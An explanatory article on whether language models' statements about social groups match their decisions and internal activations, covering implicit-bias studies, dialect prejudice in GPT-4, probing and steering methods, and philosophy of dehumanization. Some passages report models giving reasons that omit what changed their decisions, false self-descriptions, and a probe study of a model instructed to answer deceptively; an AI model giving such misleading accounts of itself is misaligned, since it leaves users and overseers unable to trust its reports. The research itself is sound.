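# Whether an AI system's words and decisions about people match how it represents them internally

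## What can diverge: statements, decisions and internal representations

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it forms the core of systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use these systems to screen job applicants and get advice, so researchers test whether the models treat social groups alike. The result can depend on what the test measures. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, overwhelmingly disagrees with blunt statements such as "women are bad at managing people". *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from the spring of 2024 in which GPT-4 was asked to write profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple running one workshop about weddings and one about management, and then to say who should lead which. GPT-4 tended to assign Ben to the management workshop and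 Julia to the wedding workshop.

One such answer doesn't show bias, since somebody has to lead each workshop. But a model that ignored gender would choose each split about half the time, and GPT-4 and six of the other seven models in the study leaned towards the stereotype. This doesn't strictly contradict GPT-4's verdict on the blunt statement, because it is possible to think that women manage well and still pick Ben. Still, anyone who had seen only that verdict would have made a bad prediction about the workshops. It isn't clear that newer models are free of the problem. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) did not repeat the workshop question, but it found stereotyped word associations in GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

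### Four measurements, three kinds of people

The contrast above is between a statement about a group and a decision about a person. Two other things can be measured and are easy to confuse with these.

One is self-description: what a model says about its own attitudes, knowledge, policies or reasons, such as "I treat all applicants alike" or "I have no information about your gender". A model produces these sentences in the same way as any others, and they may not describe anything inside it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give some clearly false examples in *The Persona Selection Model*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors", and another Claude model, running a small vending business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. They suggest that the model draws on the human characters in its training text. "I did not consider the applicant's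 gender" is more plausible and may well be true, but it needs to be checked against independent evidence. So does a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, when a reader treats it as an account of why the model decided as it did.

The other is what the model's activations encode. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes a text. Studying them is part of interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Outsiders can read activations only if the developer has published the model. With GPT-4, they can see only the text it produces, which is one reason Bai and colleagues built their tests from prompts.

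Decisions about people include recommendations and the level of detail in an answer, as well as hiring and firing. Researchers usually study these decisions with paired prompts that are identical except for a cue to group membership, such as a name. The choice of cue can determine whether a test finds bias. In an example from *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a benchmark built around indirect cues, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct declined to answer when the prompt stated a person's religion or hinted at it with a name, but gave the stereotyped answer when only a cultural attribute suggested that the person was Muslim.

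Philosophers of dehumanization draw a related line between how people regard others, how they depict them and how they treat them.

It also matters whom the model's statements and decisions affect. This may be the user. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, append lines such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer" to a professional question and study what changes. It may instead be a person described in a text submitted by someone else. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, vary the name on a résumé and ask whether the candidate should get an interview. It may also be a population rather than an individual, as in a question about which country should receive scarce vaccines first. A model could treat all job candidates equally and still explain things more simply to some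 users than to others, so a test of one of these cases provides little evidence about the other two.

### From text to activations and back to text

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and successive layers then revise these vectors. Within each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. Both components add their output to the existing vector.

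*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of the word "bank", which starts with the same numbers in a sentence about a river as in one about a deposit, but has very different numbers by the last layer. Through the same mechanism, a name at the top of a résumé can affect the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce "Yes" or "No".

The model then converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 200,000 of them. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. Lincroft and colleagues stress that each run uses only the text so far and the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. So if one user asks GPT-4 about women as managers and another asks about Julia and Ben, no step compares the two answers, and any consistency between them has to come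 from the weights.

Training sets a model's weights in phases, starting with pre-training. In this phase, the model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The resulting base model does little except continue text. It may respond to an instruction by adding more text of the same sort, and it reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately.

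Alignment training comes afterwards. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning, training the model on instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people or other models rank alternative responses and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred ones more probable.

Both of these later steps grade text. A response that endorses a stereotype ranks low, and training adjusts the weights until such responses become rare. The model may no longer associate the group with the trait, or it may keep the association but no longer express it in the situations that training covered. The grades would be the same in both cases. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders (tools that split activations into many separate features) fitted to a base model typically still work on the model after alignment training, which gives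 some reason to think that much of what the base model represented survives. This is evidence about features in general and does not show whether any particular stereotype survives.

### Directions, with numbers

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers each, rather than thousands as in real models. A researcher takes two résumés, makes one version of each with a woman's name and one with a man's, and records the activation at the last token of each version. The two résumés give (3, 6) and (5, 6) with the woman's name, and (0, 2) and (2, 2) with the man's.

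The average for the women's versions is (4, 6) and for the men's (1, 2). Subtracting the men's average from the women's gives (3, 4). Dividing this difference by its length, 5 (the square root of 9 + 16), gives (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1 in activation space along which the gender of the name varies. Fuentes and Mueller find a direction for expertise this way, and Karvonen and Marks begin with the same step for race and gender.

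A third résumé has no name on it but mentions a women's college, and its activation is (5, 5). Its projection onto the direction is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results: 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.0. The women's average projects to 7.2 and the men's to 2.2, so the new résumé lies close to the women's. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. One such probe would sort résumés by whether their projections fall above or below 4.7, the halfway point between the two averages. Researchers usually train a probe on many labelled examples instead of setting the cutoff by hand, but it sorts activations in the same way.

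Unlike the steps so far, steering changes the model's computation. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, and the remaining layers compute from the result. Adding −5 times the direction moves the new résumé's activation to where the activation for a man's résumé would be.

Erasure removes the direction instead. The crude version subtracts the whole projection, leaving zero, but zero is not neutral in this example because it lies beyond the men's average. Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing severely impaired the Gemma-3 models they tried, so they set the projection to the midpoint between the two groups. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models select an output language, sets the component to its value in an average activation, which would give the same result here.

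| What happens to the third résumé | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Steering by −5 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Erasure to zero | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Erasure to the midpoint | (3.62, 3.16) | 4.7 |

### What a probe shows and what an intervention shows

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about gender in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But a probe can also score well by memorizing individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard precaution, a control task in which researchers assign random labels to words. If the probe learns the random labels just as well, its original score is little evidence that the activations encode gender.

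A model might compute something while producing an answer without using it in that answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a probe for the truth of factual statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively. The study split the model's activations into features and removed small sets of them. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's own True/False answer flipped that answer for 10.5 percent of statements, averaged over five repeats. Removing an equal number of features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 5.9 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The gap was narrower on statements that weren't used to choose the features, at 12.2 percent against 8.5 percent. The features that matter to the probe therefore only partly overlap with those that affect the model's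 answer.

The toy numbers show one way this can happen. The second number in each activation is by itself a cleaner detector than the direction (0.6, 0.8), because it is 6 for both women's versions and 2 for both men's. But swapping the name changes both numbers, so imitating the swap requires moving both. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found a corresponding split in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed the output in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Steering worked better along directions closer to the plain difference of averages. A disappointing result from steering along a good probe's direction may therefore reflect the choice of direction more than the model.

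Interventions can also mislead, because a hard enough push in any direction will disturb a model. To control for this, *Steering the Language Axis* repeats its interventions with random directions of the same length, and Sadeghi and Becker compare directions only when they disturb unrelated sentences equally.

The size of the steering change also matters. In the example, changing the name moves the projection by 5. If the researcher steers by 50 and the hiring decision changes, this shows that the direction can affect decisions, but not that an ordinary change of name ever does so. Erasure tests more directly whether the direction contributes to the model's ordinary decisions. If the model accepts more women than men, and fixing the projection at its midpoint closes the gap, then the gap depended on that direction or on something removed with it. If decisions were equal to begin with, erasure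 has no gap to close, and steering can show only what the direction would do under a larger change.

### Patterns of divergence

A divergence is a difference between groups that appears at one level and is absent or reversed at another. The workshop case shows the most familiar pattern, in which a model's statements are even-handed but its decisions are not. In a reversal, the model's statements favour one group while its decisions favour the other.

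A model's self-descriptions can fail in two ways, which require different evidence. Its stated reasons for a decision may omit something that changed the decision. Paired prompts are enough to establish this, without access to the activations. Its output may also deny that it has information about a person when a probe can read that information from its activations. The probe alone makes the denial doubtful, but showing that the information also affects the model's answers requires intervening on the model's internals.

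Fuentes and Mueller point out that bias can also appear in a model's activations without appearing in its decisions, or the reverse. If activations differ between groups but decisions do not, the difference may have no effect on behaviour, the measure of behaviour may be too coarse to detect the effect, or the effect may appear only with other prompts. Uneven decisions with no difference in activations are harder to establish, because a probe checks one property at one layer, usually along a single direction, and the model may encode the group elsewhere or in a form that no single direction captures. A finding of no difference is therefore weaker for activations than for yes-or-no decisions, which researchers can count.

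All of these comparisons assume that the two measurements concern the same people and the same trait. If a statement about women in general doesn't match a decision about one female user, the gap could come from the difference between stating and deciding, or from the difference between the group and the individual.

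## Regarding, depicting and treating people

People can also speak of a group in one way, act towards it in another and think of it in a third. Philosophers have argued over such mismatches in cases of dehumanization. *The mirage of a “paradox” of dehumanization* (Kronfeldner, 2024) defines dehumanization as regarding, depicting or treating a human being as not human or as less human. In one of Kronfeldner's examples, one of the traffickers selling a woman into forced prostitution calls her a "zombie piece of flesh" and spits in her face, but when questioned agrees that she belongs to the human species and has a mind and rights. Kronfeldner thinks this is still dehumanization, because someone can recognize a person as human in one way while denying it in another. Sceptics about dehumanization think the trafficker's admission undermines the charge.

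### Three levels and three senses of "human"

Kronfeldner separates three levels of dehumanization. It is cognitive when someone regards others as less than human or not human at all, rhetorical when someone depicts them that way, and behavioural when someone subjects them to inhuman treatment.

The word "human" has several senses in this debate. In the group sense, being human means belonging to a group, usually the species Homo sapiens. In the property sense, it means having the capacities people consider typical of that group, such as reason or agency. In the moral sense, it means having moral standing, for instance human rights. A person can deny that someone is human in any of these senses, completely or to a degree, without denying it in the others. In Kronfeldner's example, Aristotle attributed less reason to women than to Greek men and used this to justify women's lower status. Women's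 obvious membership in the same species was irrelevant to his argument.

Psychologists mostly study denials of humanity that come in degrees. They may ask people how strongly a group shows traits such as rationality or warmth, or have them place the group on a drawing that runs from an ape to an upright modern human. In their review of this work, *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026) stress that people can dehumanize others without literally believing they are animals or objects.

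According to Kronfeldner, the three levels need not explain or imply one another. A propagandist can call people vermin for effect, and a participant in an experiment can rate a group as less than human without ever harming anyone in it. Kronfeldner therefore distinguishes describing a wrong from explaining it. Evidence at one level is enough to describe an act as dehumanizing. Explaining the act by what the perpetrator thought requires showing that the perpetrator had the thought and that it helped cause the act. The causal requirement is easy to forget. In a language model, a successful erasure provides evidence of causation that a successful probe does not.

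A maximalist standard counts a case as dehumanization only if the denial of humanity is complete and occurs at every level and in every sense, while a minimalist standard requires only some degree of denial at one level and in one sense. Kronfeldner favours the minimalist standard but concedes that neither has an ultimate justification.

### The Aché case

The argument started with a case from Paraguay, where the Aché people suffered mass killings in the 1960s and 1970s and perpetrators sold Aché women into prostitution. The perpetrators thought of themselves as "men of reason" and described the Aché as animal-like, without reason, and as "rabid rats" to be exterminated. In 1989 the genocide scholar Kuper remarked that selling young women into prostitution was hardly consistent with describing them as rodents, and advised against accepting talk of dehumanization too readily. Scholars still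 dispute parts of this history, including whether it was a genocide, but Kronfeldner takes the details that Kuper used as given.

Kuper didn't say where the inconsistency lay, so Kronfeldner reconstructs an argument with two premises. The first is that selling a woman into forced prostitution involves recognizing her as a human being, since nobody can do this to a rat. Later sceptics add that wanting to humiliate or dominate someone depends on seeing them as having a mind. The second premise is that nobody can consistently recognize a being as human while equating it with something that is not human or less than human. If both premises are true, the perpetrators can't have meant what they said about rats and were only talking "as if" it were true.

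Whether the sale involved recognition depends on the sense of "human". In the moral sense it involved the opposite, since selling a woman violates her standing as a person with rights. The philosopher Mikkola argues that violating someone's legitimate interests in this way is enough to dehumanize them, whatever the perpetrator was thinking. A sceptic can answer that this doesn't explain why the perpetrators acted as they did, and Kronfeldner agrees that the two sides then reach an impasse. The property sense allows a reply that addresses the perpetrators' thinking. They are recorded as saying that the Aché lacked reason, and a man can sell a woman while thinking that she has less reason than he does, perhaps without ever having considered what species she belongs to.

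The perpetrators may also have seen the women as both human and less than human. Smith, discussed below, holds that one person can have both thoughts even though they cannot both be true. Or the thoughts may not conflict, because "human" means something different in each. In *‘They’re Not True Humans’*, Phillips tested whether people use the word in two ways. In the first of four experiments, 413 participants read about either a human or an alien, who was either very kind or a sadistic killer, and then rated how natural certain sentences sounded, from 1 to 7. The claim that someone is biologically human but not "a true human" averaged 4.41 for the evil human and 3.28 for the evil alien. The reverse claim, that someone is not biologically human but is a true human, averaged 4.71 for the kind alien and 3.43 for the kind human.

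This supports the idea of two meanings, but not very strongly. The higher averages are only slightly above the midpoint of the scale, and a fictional serial killer is very different from a slandered ethnic group.

To keep both premises, Kronfeldner notes, a sceptic would have to hold that the perpetrators fully recognized the Aché women as human in all three senses and acted out of hatred or indifference, and that the talk of rats was rhetoric with no counterpart in their thinking. Kronfeldner accepts that this is possible and that only more evidence about the case could settle the question. But the sceptic has more to prove, because under the minimalist standard dehumanization in one sense and to some degree is enough, so denying it requires ruling out all three senses.

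That imbalance, though, comes from the choice of standard, not from anything we know about the Aché, so a sceptic who rejects the minimalist standard can also reject the imbalance. Both sides can agree that we have a record of the rhetoric and the treatment but not of what the perpetrators thought.

### Attitudes, practices and contradictory beliefs

Smith (2025), in *Real Dehumanization*, objects to using one word for such different things. For Smith, dehumanization is the attitude of conceiving of others as less than human creatures, with less intrinsic value than human beings. The attitude is contradictory. We automatically see other people as human when we meet them, but we also defer to supposed experts, some of whom tell us that a certain group only looks human. The dehumanizer holds both representations at once. Smith thinks this is why dehumanizers so often find their victims uncanny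 or monstrous, and why someone who sees others as nothing more than animals is probably not dehumanizing them.

Smith's main example is an interview with Maria, who took part in a mob attack on Roma people in the Romanian village of Hadareni in 1993. Maria denied that killing them was murder because, she said, they were "not really people". She then called them both vermin and criminals, though only people can be criminals. A reader who follows the philosopher Donald Davidson will look for the interpretation that makes Maria most coherent and conclude that "vermin" was an insult, but one who follows Freud expects minds to contain contradictions and can take both statements as sincere.

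Smith turns to testimony to choose between these readings. Wilhelm Bayer, a doctor who faced charges after the war for his part in the Nazi killing of disabled children, argued that he had committed no crime against humanity because the children were not human beings. Bayer had an obvious motive to say so. Smith answers that similar claims about disabled children go back at least to Martin Luther, but this shows only that the idea was available, not that Bayer believed it. Werner Catel, another doctor in the programme, is a better witness because he was still describing such children as soulless beings in a book and a magazine interview in the 1960s. Smith also cites a 2025 study by Landry and colleagues, in which a significant proportion of participants who had rated a group as subhuman said they meant it literally. Smith knows of no other study that asked participants this.

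On the other side, Smith regards Kate Manne, whose main subject is misogyny, as the most influential sceptic. In Kronfeldner's summary, Manne argues that a misogynist believes women deserve punishment when they stop giving the care, love and service he expects, and that one can only believe this about human beings. Kronfeldner points out that Phillips describes much the same state of mind but calls it dehumanization. Manne and Phillips may therefore disagree about the standard for dehumanization, with Manne requiring a complete denial of humanity and Phillips a partial one.

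Manne also argues that the attitudes behind a person's actions are often impossible to know, so if misogyny were defined by attitudes, women would be unable to tell when they had encountered it. Killmister (2024) applies this argument to dehumanization in *A Metaphysics of Dehumanization* (*Philosophers' Imprint*). Killmister treats "human" as a social status, like being money or being prime minister. A community has rules about who holds the status and what it entitles them to, such as human rights, a name, and some ceremony when they die. In this account, dehumanization consists of acts and practices that weaken people's hold on the status.

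Killmister gives the example of elderly care. Staff in some Australian homes called residents "the Os and the Qs", after the shapes of their open mouths, and one resident told an inquiry about waiting hours for help to reach the toilet. Killmister attributes the neglect to economic decisions and indifference, which didn't require anyone there to think of the residents as monsters. Smith's account cannot count this as dehumanization.

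Mikkola would say that an employer who refuses to hire a single mother out of prejudice dehumanizes her. Killmister calls this unjust but not dehumanizing, because it doesn't violate anything that people are owed simply as human beings. So it is disputed whether biased hiring, by a person or a model, is dehumanization. The distinction between regarding, depicting and treating is useful for studying such bias either way.

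Eric Schwitzgebel objects to Smith on different grounds. His essay *Believing in Monsters* (Nautilus, 2020) argues that to believe something is to be generally disposed to act and react as if it were true. Believing that Black and white people are equally intelligent, for example, means both sincerely saying so and showing no bias against Black applicants when hiring for a job that requires intelligence. On this view, nobody can fully hold two contradictory beliefs, any more than someone can be both an extreme extravert and an extreme introvert. A person who says the two groups are equally intelligent but shows bias in hiring is in an "in-between" state, and it would be inaccurate to say either that they believe it or that they don't.

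Schwitzgebel is willing to say that such a person has conflicting representations, and Smith commits only to "beliefs or belief-like states", so their views may be closer than they sound. The choice of words matters more for deciding what evidence to collect, because a conflict between representations has to be looked for inside a mind or a model, while an in-between state shows up in a wide enough sample of what someone says and does.

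### What could count as the cognitive level in a language model

Kronfeldner writes about people, so applying the three levels to language models is an analogy. Two of the levels, depicting and treating, apply to models fairly easily. A model depicts people when it describes a group or a person, and evaluators already score such text. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) includes a rubric for output that portrays a protected group as animals, vermin, disease or machines. A model treats people when it recommends a candidate or gives one user a fuller answer than another. Depicting and treating are less distinct in models than in people, because the model produces text in both cases. For example, a model's "No" in response to a prompt about a résumé becomes treatment when an employer acts on it.

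The concept of regarding is harder to apply to AI systems, and some work on AI and dehumanization doesn't need it. *The algorithmic other* (Love, 2026) discusses how classification systems turn existing social hierarchies into calculations. *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem*, by Fritts and Cabrera, discusses the worry among human resources staff that algorithms will dehumanize the hiring process. A hiring system could do harm in either way without representing any applicant as less than human, much as Killmister's care homes do.

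Researchers who want to know how a model regards people can read and alter its every activation if the developer has published the model, whereas nobody can now inspect what the perpetrators in Paraguay were thinking. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for examining a model's internals. One of their examples is a model that interviews job candidates and uses race or gender but gives different reasons for its recommendations, so reading those reasons won't reveal that it used either.

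Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way the model tags a sentence as true or false and uses that tag when generating text. They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy, meaning that what researchers decode from the model should mostly be true on questions the model should be able to answer correctly. This restricts the test to settled facts, where truth tends to coincide with other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained for accuracy alone. The training data contained no negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When the test on common facts included them, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, which showed that the probes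 had not learned to detect truth.

A representation is coherent if it classifies "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, classifies a sentence and its negation in opposite ways, and classifies combinations of sentences sensibly. Coherence alone has the same weakness as accuracy alone, because what most Westerners believe can also be fairly coherent. One shouldn't expect perfect coherence, since *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the beliefs it measured in models were rarely exactly coherent, though they usually needed only modest adjustment to become so. The paper used controlled factual questions, so it is a poor guide to how coherently a model represents social groups.

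Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the qualities that predict job performance. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence that models may not meet this requirement. In work by Marks and Tegmark, the direction for truth seemed to differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. A model could track truth piecemeal, but nobody could then decode its view on a new subject, so Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement.

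To count as used, a representation must affect what the model writes in the way a belief would. Suppose a user who wants to stay dry asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood, and its recommendation switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, this is evidence that the model uses the representation. The test is less clear for beliefs than for grammar because a model's answer also depends on what it is trying to do, and a true belief can help it deceive people as well as inform them.

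These criteria fit facts better than attitudes. If a model represents some people as mattering less than others, there is no agreed list of correct answers for checking whether that representation is accurate. Work that applies the criteria to other subjects has had the same problem. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) dropped accuracy because its topics were subjective, and relied on coherence and consistency. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies the criteria to representations of emotion, finds good evidence of use and partial evidence of coherence, but concludes that uniformity has not been established and that accuracy has no meaning for these representations.

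Harding's criteria, which Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, may better fit a simpler property, such as the gender that a model attributes to a user. Harding asks whether a pattern of activations carries information about the property, whether the model uses the pattern for its task, and whether the pattern could be wrong. The last criterion suggests a test. If the model mistakes a man's message for a woman's and gives him answers like those women get, it is responding to the gender it has represented and not to his actual gender. This would show that the model represents gender and acts on it, but not that it regards women as inferior.

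### Belief without an inner state

Herrmann and Levinstein admit that many accounts of belief require no particular internal representation. Schwitzgebel's and Stalnaker's are two examples. On Stalnaker's account, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it in a survey of theories, someone believes a thing if they are inclined to do what would get them what they want in a world where that thing, and whatever else they believe, is true. On such a view, a model's activations alone could not settle what it believes. One has to look at how it behaves across many situations, and not only at its answer to a direct question. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) likewise examines whether a model's explanation is connected to the structure of its behaviour, and not only whether it sounds plausible.

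Smolin and Wilder (2026) devised a way to measure this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models descriptions of 500 patients and asked 16 questions about each. One question asked for the probability that the patient had chronic kidney disease, two asked for rougher ratings of that probability, and 13 asked, under varying instructions, whether to test the patient. They did the same for 500 situations in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and for 500 comparisons from social science experiments whose results the model had to predict.

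They then supposed that one hidden number, z, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. It runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision they fitted

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × (log-odds of z), where b is greater than 0.

A higher z therefore always makes "yes" more likely, and the model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" when the log-odds of z equal −a/b. If a/b is 0.69, this happens at odds of 1 to 2, or z = 1/3. That threshold is right for a model told to say yes whenever the probability exceeds one third, for one deciding whether to take a bet that wins two points or loses one, and for one told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

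To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Weak models often required more confidence when the same decision was presented as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the study plots, stayed close to the threshold in its instructions however the question was framed. In the best models, the model's stated probability predicted its decisions almost as well as all its other answers combined.

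Hypothetical bets turn out to be informative about a model's beliefs, at least with capable models. Herrmann and Levinstein argued in 2024 that behaviour was a poor guide to those beliefs, partly because a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money.

It also shows that a model's decisions can match what it says. But none of these tasks compares a model's stated view of a social group with its decision about a member of that group. Developers have strong reasons to train models not to disparage women as managers, but no comparable reason to train them to misstate the probability of kidney disease. Agreement between words and decisions in the medical case is therefore weak evidence that a model's words and decisions about social groups also agree.

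Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief can be partly specific to a single run. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. How a model regards an applicant could vary between runs in the same way, and one transcript would then be weak evidence about the model in general.

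If belief is a pattern of behaviour, a model has no separate beliefs at the cognitive level. GPT-4, whose workshop assignments didn't match its statements about women, would be in one of Schwitzgebel's in-between states, and its activations could at most explain how that state arose. If belief requires an internal representation, researchers can ask whether that representation agrees with the assignments or the statements. They don't have to settle which definition is right before they start work, but they do need to say which one they are using when they report that a model "believes" something about a group.

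### Knowing a stereotype and applying it

Even a clear association between women and poor management in a model's activations may reflect only the information that many people hold this stereotype. A model needs this information to recognize prejudice, for example to identify a sexist joke or to explain why a prejudiced boss in a novel promotes the wrong person.

Representing the generalization as true is a further step, and applying it to somebody is another. Suppose a model reads a résumé that lists ten years of successful management, and rates the candidate's leadership lower when the name is "Julia" than when it is "Ben". The model has then applied something about gender to Julia, regardless of what it would say about women in general. Another model might represent an accurate generalization, such as that most nurses are women, but not apply it when the text says that a particular nurse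 is a man. Applying a generalization also doesn't require fully believing it. Schwitzgebel makes this point about people, who can act on a dehumanizing ideology without full belief in it.

A probe for truth won't reliably separate the first two possibilities, because of the problem Herrmann and Levinstein raise about what most Westerners believe. If a probe responds strongly to "women are worse managers", it may be tracking how often people say so. A researcher could check this with statements that are popular but false and statements that are true but not widely believed. If the probe responds more strongly to the popular ones, it doesn't show what the model takes to be true.

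Paired prompts test whether a model applies a stereotype. If its rating changes with the name on the résumé, a researcher can erase the association from the model's representations to see whether the rating depended on it. Suppose Julia and Ben then get equal ratings, but the model can still explain the stereotype. In that case, the gap in ratings depended on what the researcher erased, and enough knowledge of the stereotype remains elsewhere in the model to explain it. If the ratings stay unequal and the model can no longer explain the stereotype, the erasure removed the knowledge but not the bias. If the gap and the ability to explain the stereotype both disappear, the bias and the knowledge may share a representation, or the erasure may have damaged the model more widely. Erasing random directions for comparison would help to rule out wider damage.

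A model may also apply a stereotype in some situations and not in others. In the *ImplicitBBQ* example, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct applied one only when a cultural detail hinted at the person's religion. To answer as it did, the model must have linked the detail to the religion and the religion to the stereotype. The stereotype was evidently also available to the model when it declined to answer, and detecting the stereotype with a probe would not have predicted which prompt would elicit it.

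## Judgements about speakers of African American English

A person's way of writing can suggest their race even if they never mention it. African American English (AAE) is a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. It has its own grammar, in which "she be drinking" means she usually drinks. People are known to judge its speakers harshly. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which listeners found a Black speaker's alibi less trustworthy in AAE than in standard English.

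Their own study, published in *Nature*, tested whether language models do the same. It was the first to show a wide gap between what models say about a group and how they judge its members when the prompt doesn't name the group. GPT-4 favoured words such as "brilliant" and "intelligent" when the prompt mentioned Black people, but when the prompt contained only a tweet in AAE, it favoured "suspicious" and "aggressive" for the tweet's author.

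### Matched guise probing

The method adapts a sociolinguistics experiment, the matched guise technique, in which people hear the same message in two dialects and rate the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues started with 2,019 tweets in AAE, each paired with a translation into standard English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

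The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave each of 37 adjectives as the next word. Small changes in wording can shift these probabilities, so they repeated this with nine different prompts.

The score for an adjective *x* compares the two versions of each tweet and averages over the *n* pairs:

score(*x*) = (1/*n*) × the sum over all pairs of ln [P(*x* after the AAE version) / P(*x* after the standard version)]

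Here is an example with three pairs and invented probabilities for the word "lazy".

| Pair | After AAE | After standard English | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3 | 1.10 |

The average logarithm is 0.60, a positive score, which means "lazy" is about 1.8 times as probable after AAE as after standard English. A negative score would tie the word to standard English. The score doesn't show that the model judges the author to be lazy, since the probability of "lazy" never exceeds 0.6 percent here and "kind" might be ten times as probable after both versions.

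Speakers of different dialects also often write about different things, so Hofmann and colleagues ran a second test with 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect. In that test, they averaged the probabilities for each dialect before taking the logarithm of the ratio, which would give ln(0.013/0.007) = 0.62 in the example. The results of the two tests were mostly consistent, and the researchers pooled them.

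To test how the models describe people when race is explicit, the researchers replaced the tweet with a word for race, as in "A person who is Black tends to be", and compared the results with those for the same prompt about white people.

The translations aren't perfect. The preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), includes five sample pairs. In one, "finna go to sleep", which means "about to go to sleep", becomes "finally going to sleep". In another, "guy" replaces the n-word. Some of the difference between the versions could come from single words that have little to do with grammar.

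### The adjectives, and surveys since 1933

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 model versions: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained with human feedback. OpenAI's interface revealed only GPT-4's five most probable next tokens, so the researchers restricted the model to the 37 adjectives and treated those outside the top five as equally probable.

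The adjectives came from a series of surveys, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose from a list the five words that best described an ethnic group.

| Who judged, and whom | Five strongest adjectives |
|---|---|
| Survey participants in 1933, African Americans | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Survey participants in 2012, African Americans | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
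| GPT-2, race named | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT-2, AAE text | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, AAE text | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

In the later models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all five adjectives were positive when the prompt named race, and all five were negative when it contained AAE. GPT-2 was negative in both conditions.

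The researchers also measured how highly each model ranked the adjectives that people had chosen in each survey. Perfect agreement would score 1, and chance would score about 0.16. With paired tweets, the models' rankings for AAE scored 0.38 against the 1933 survey and 0.21 against the 2012 survey. The models' associations with AAE thus resembled the prejudices of the 1930s more than those of recent decades.

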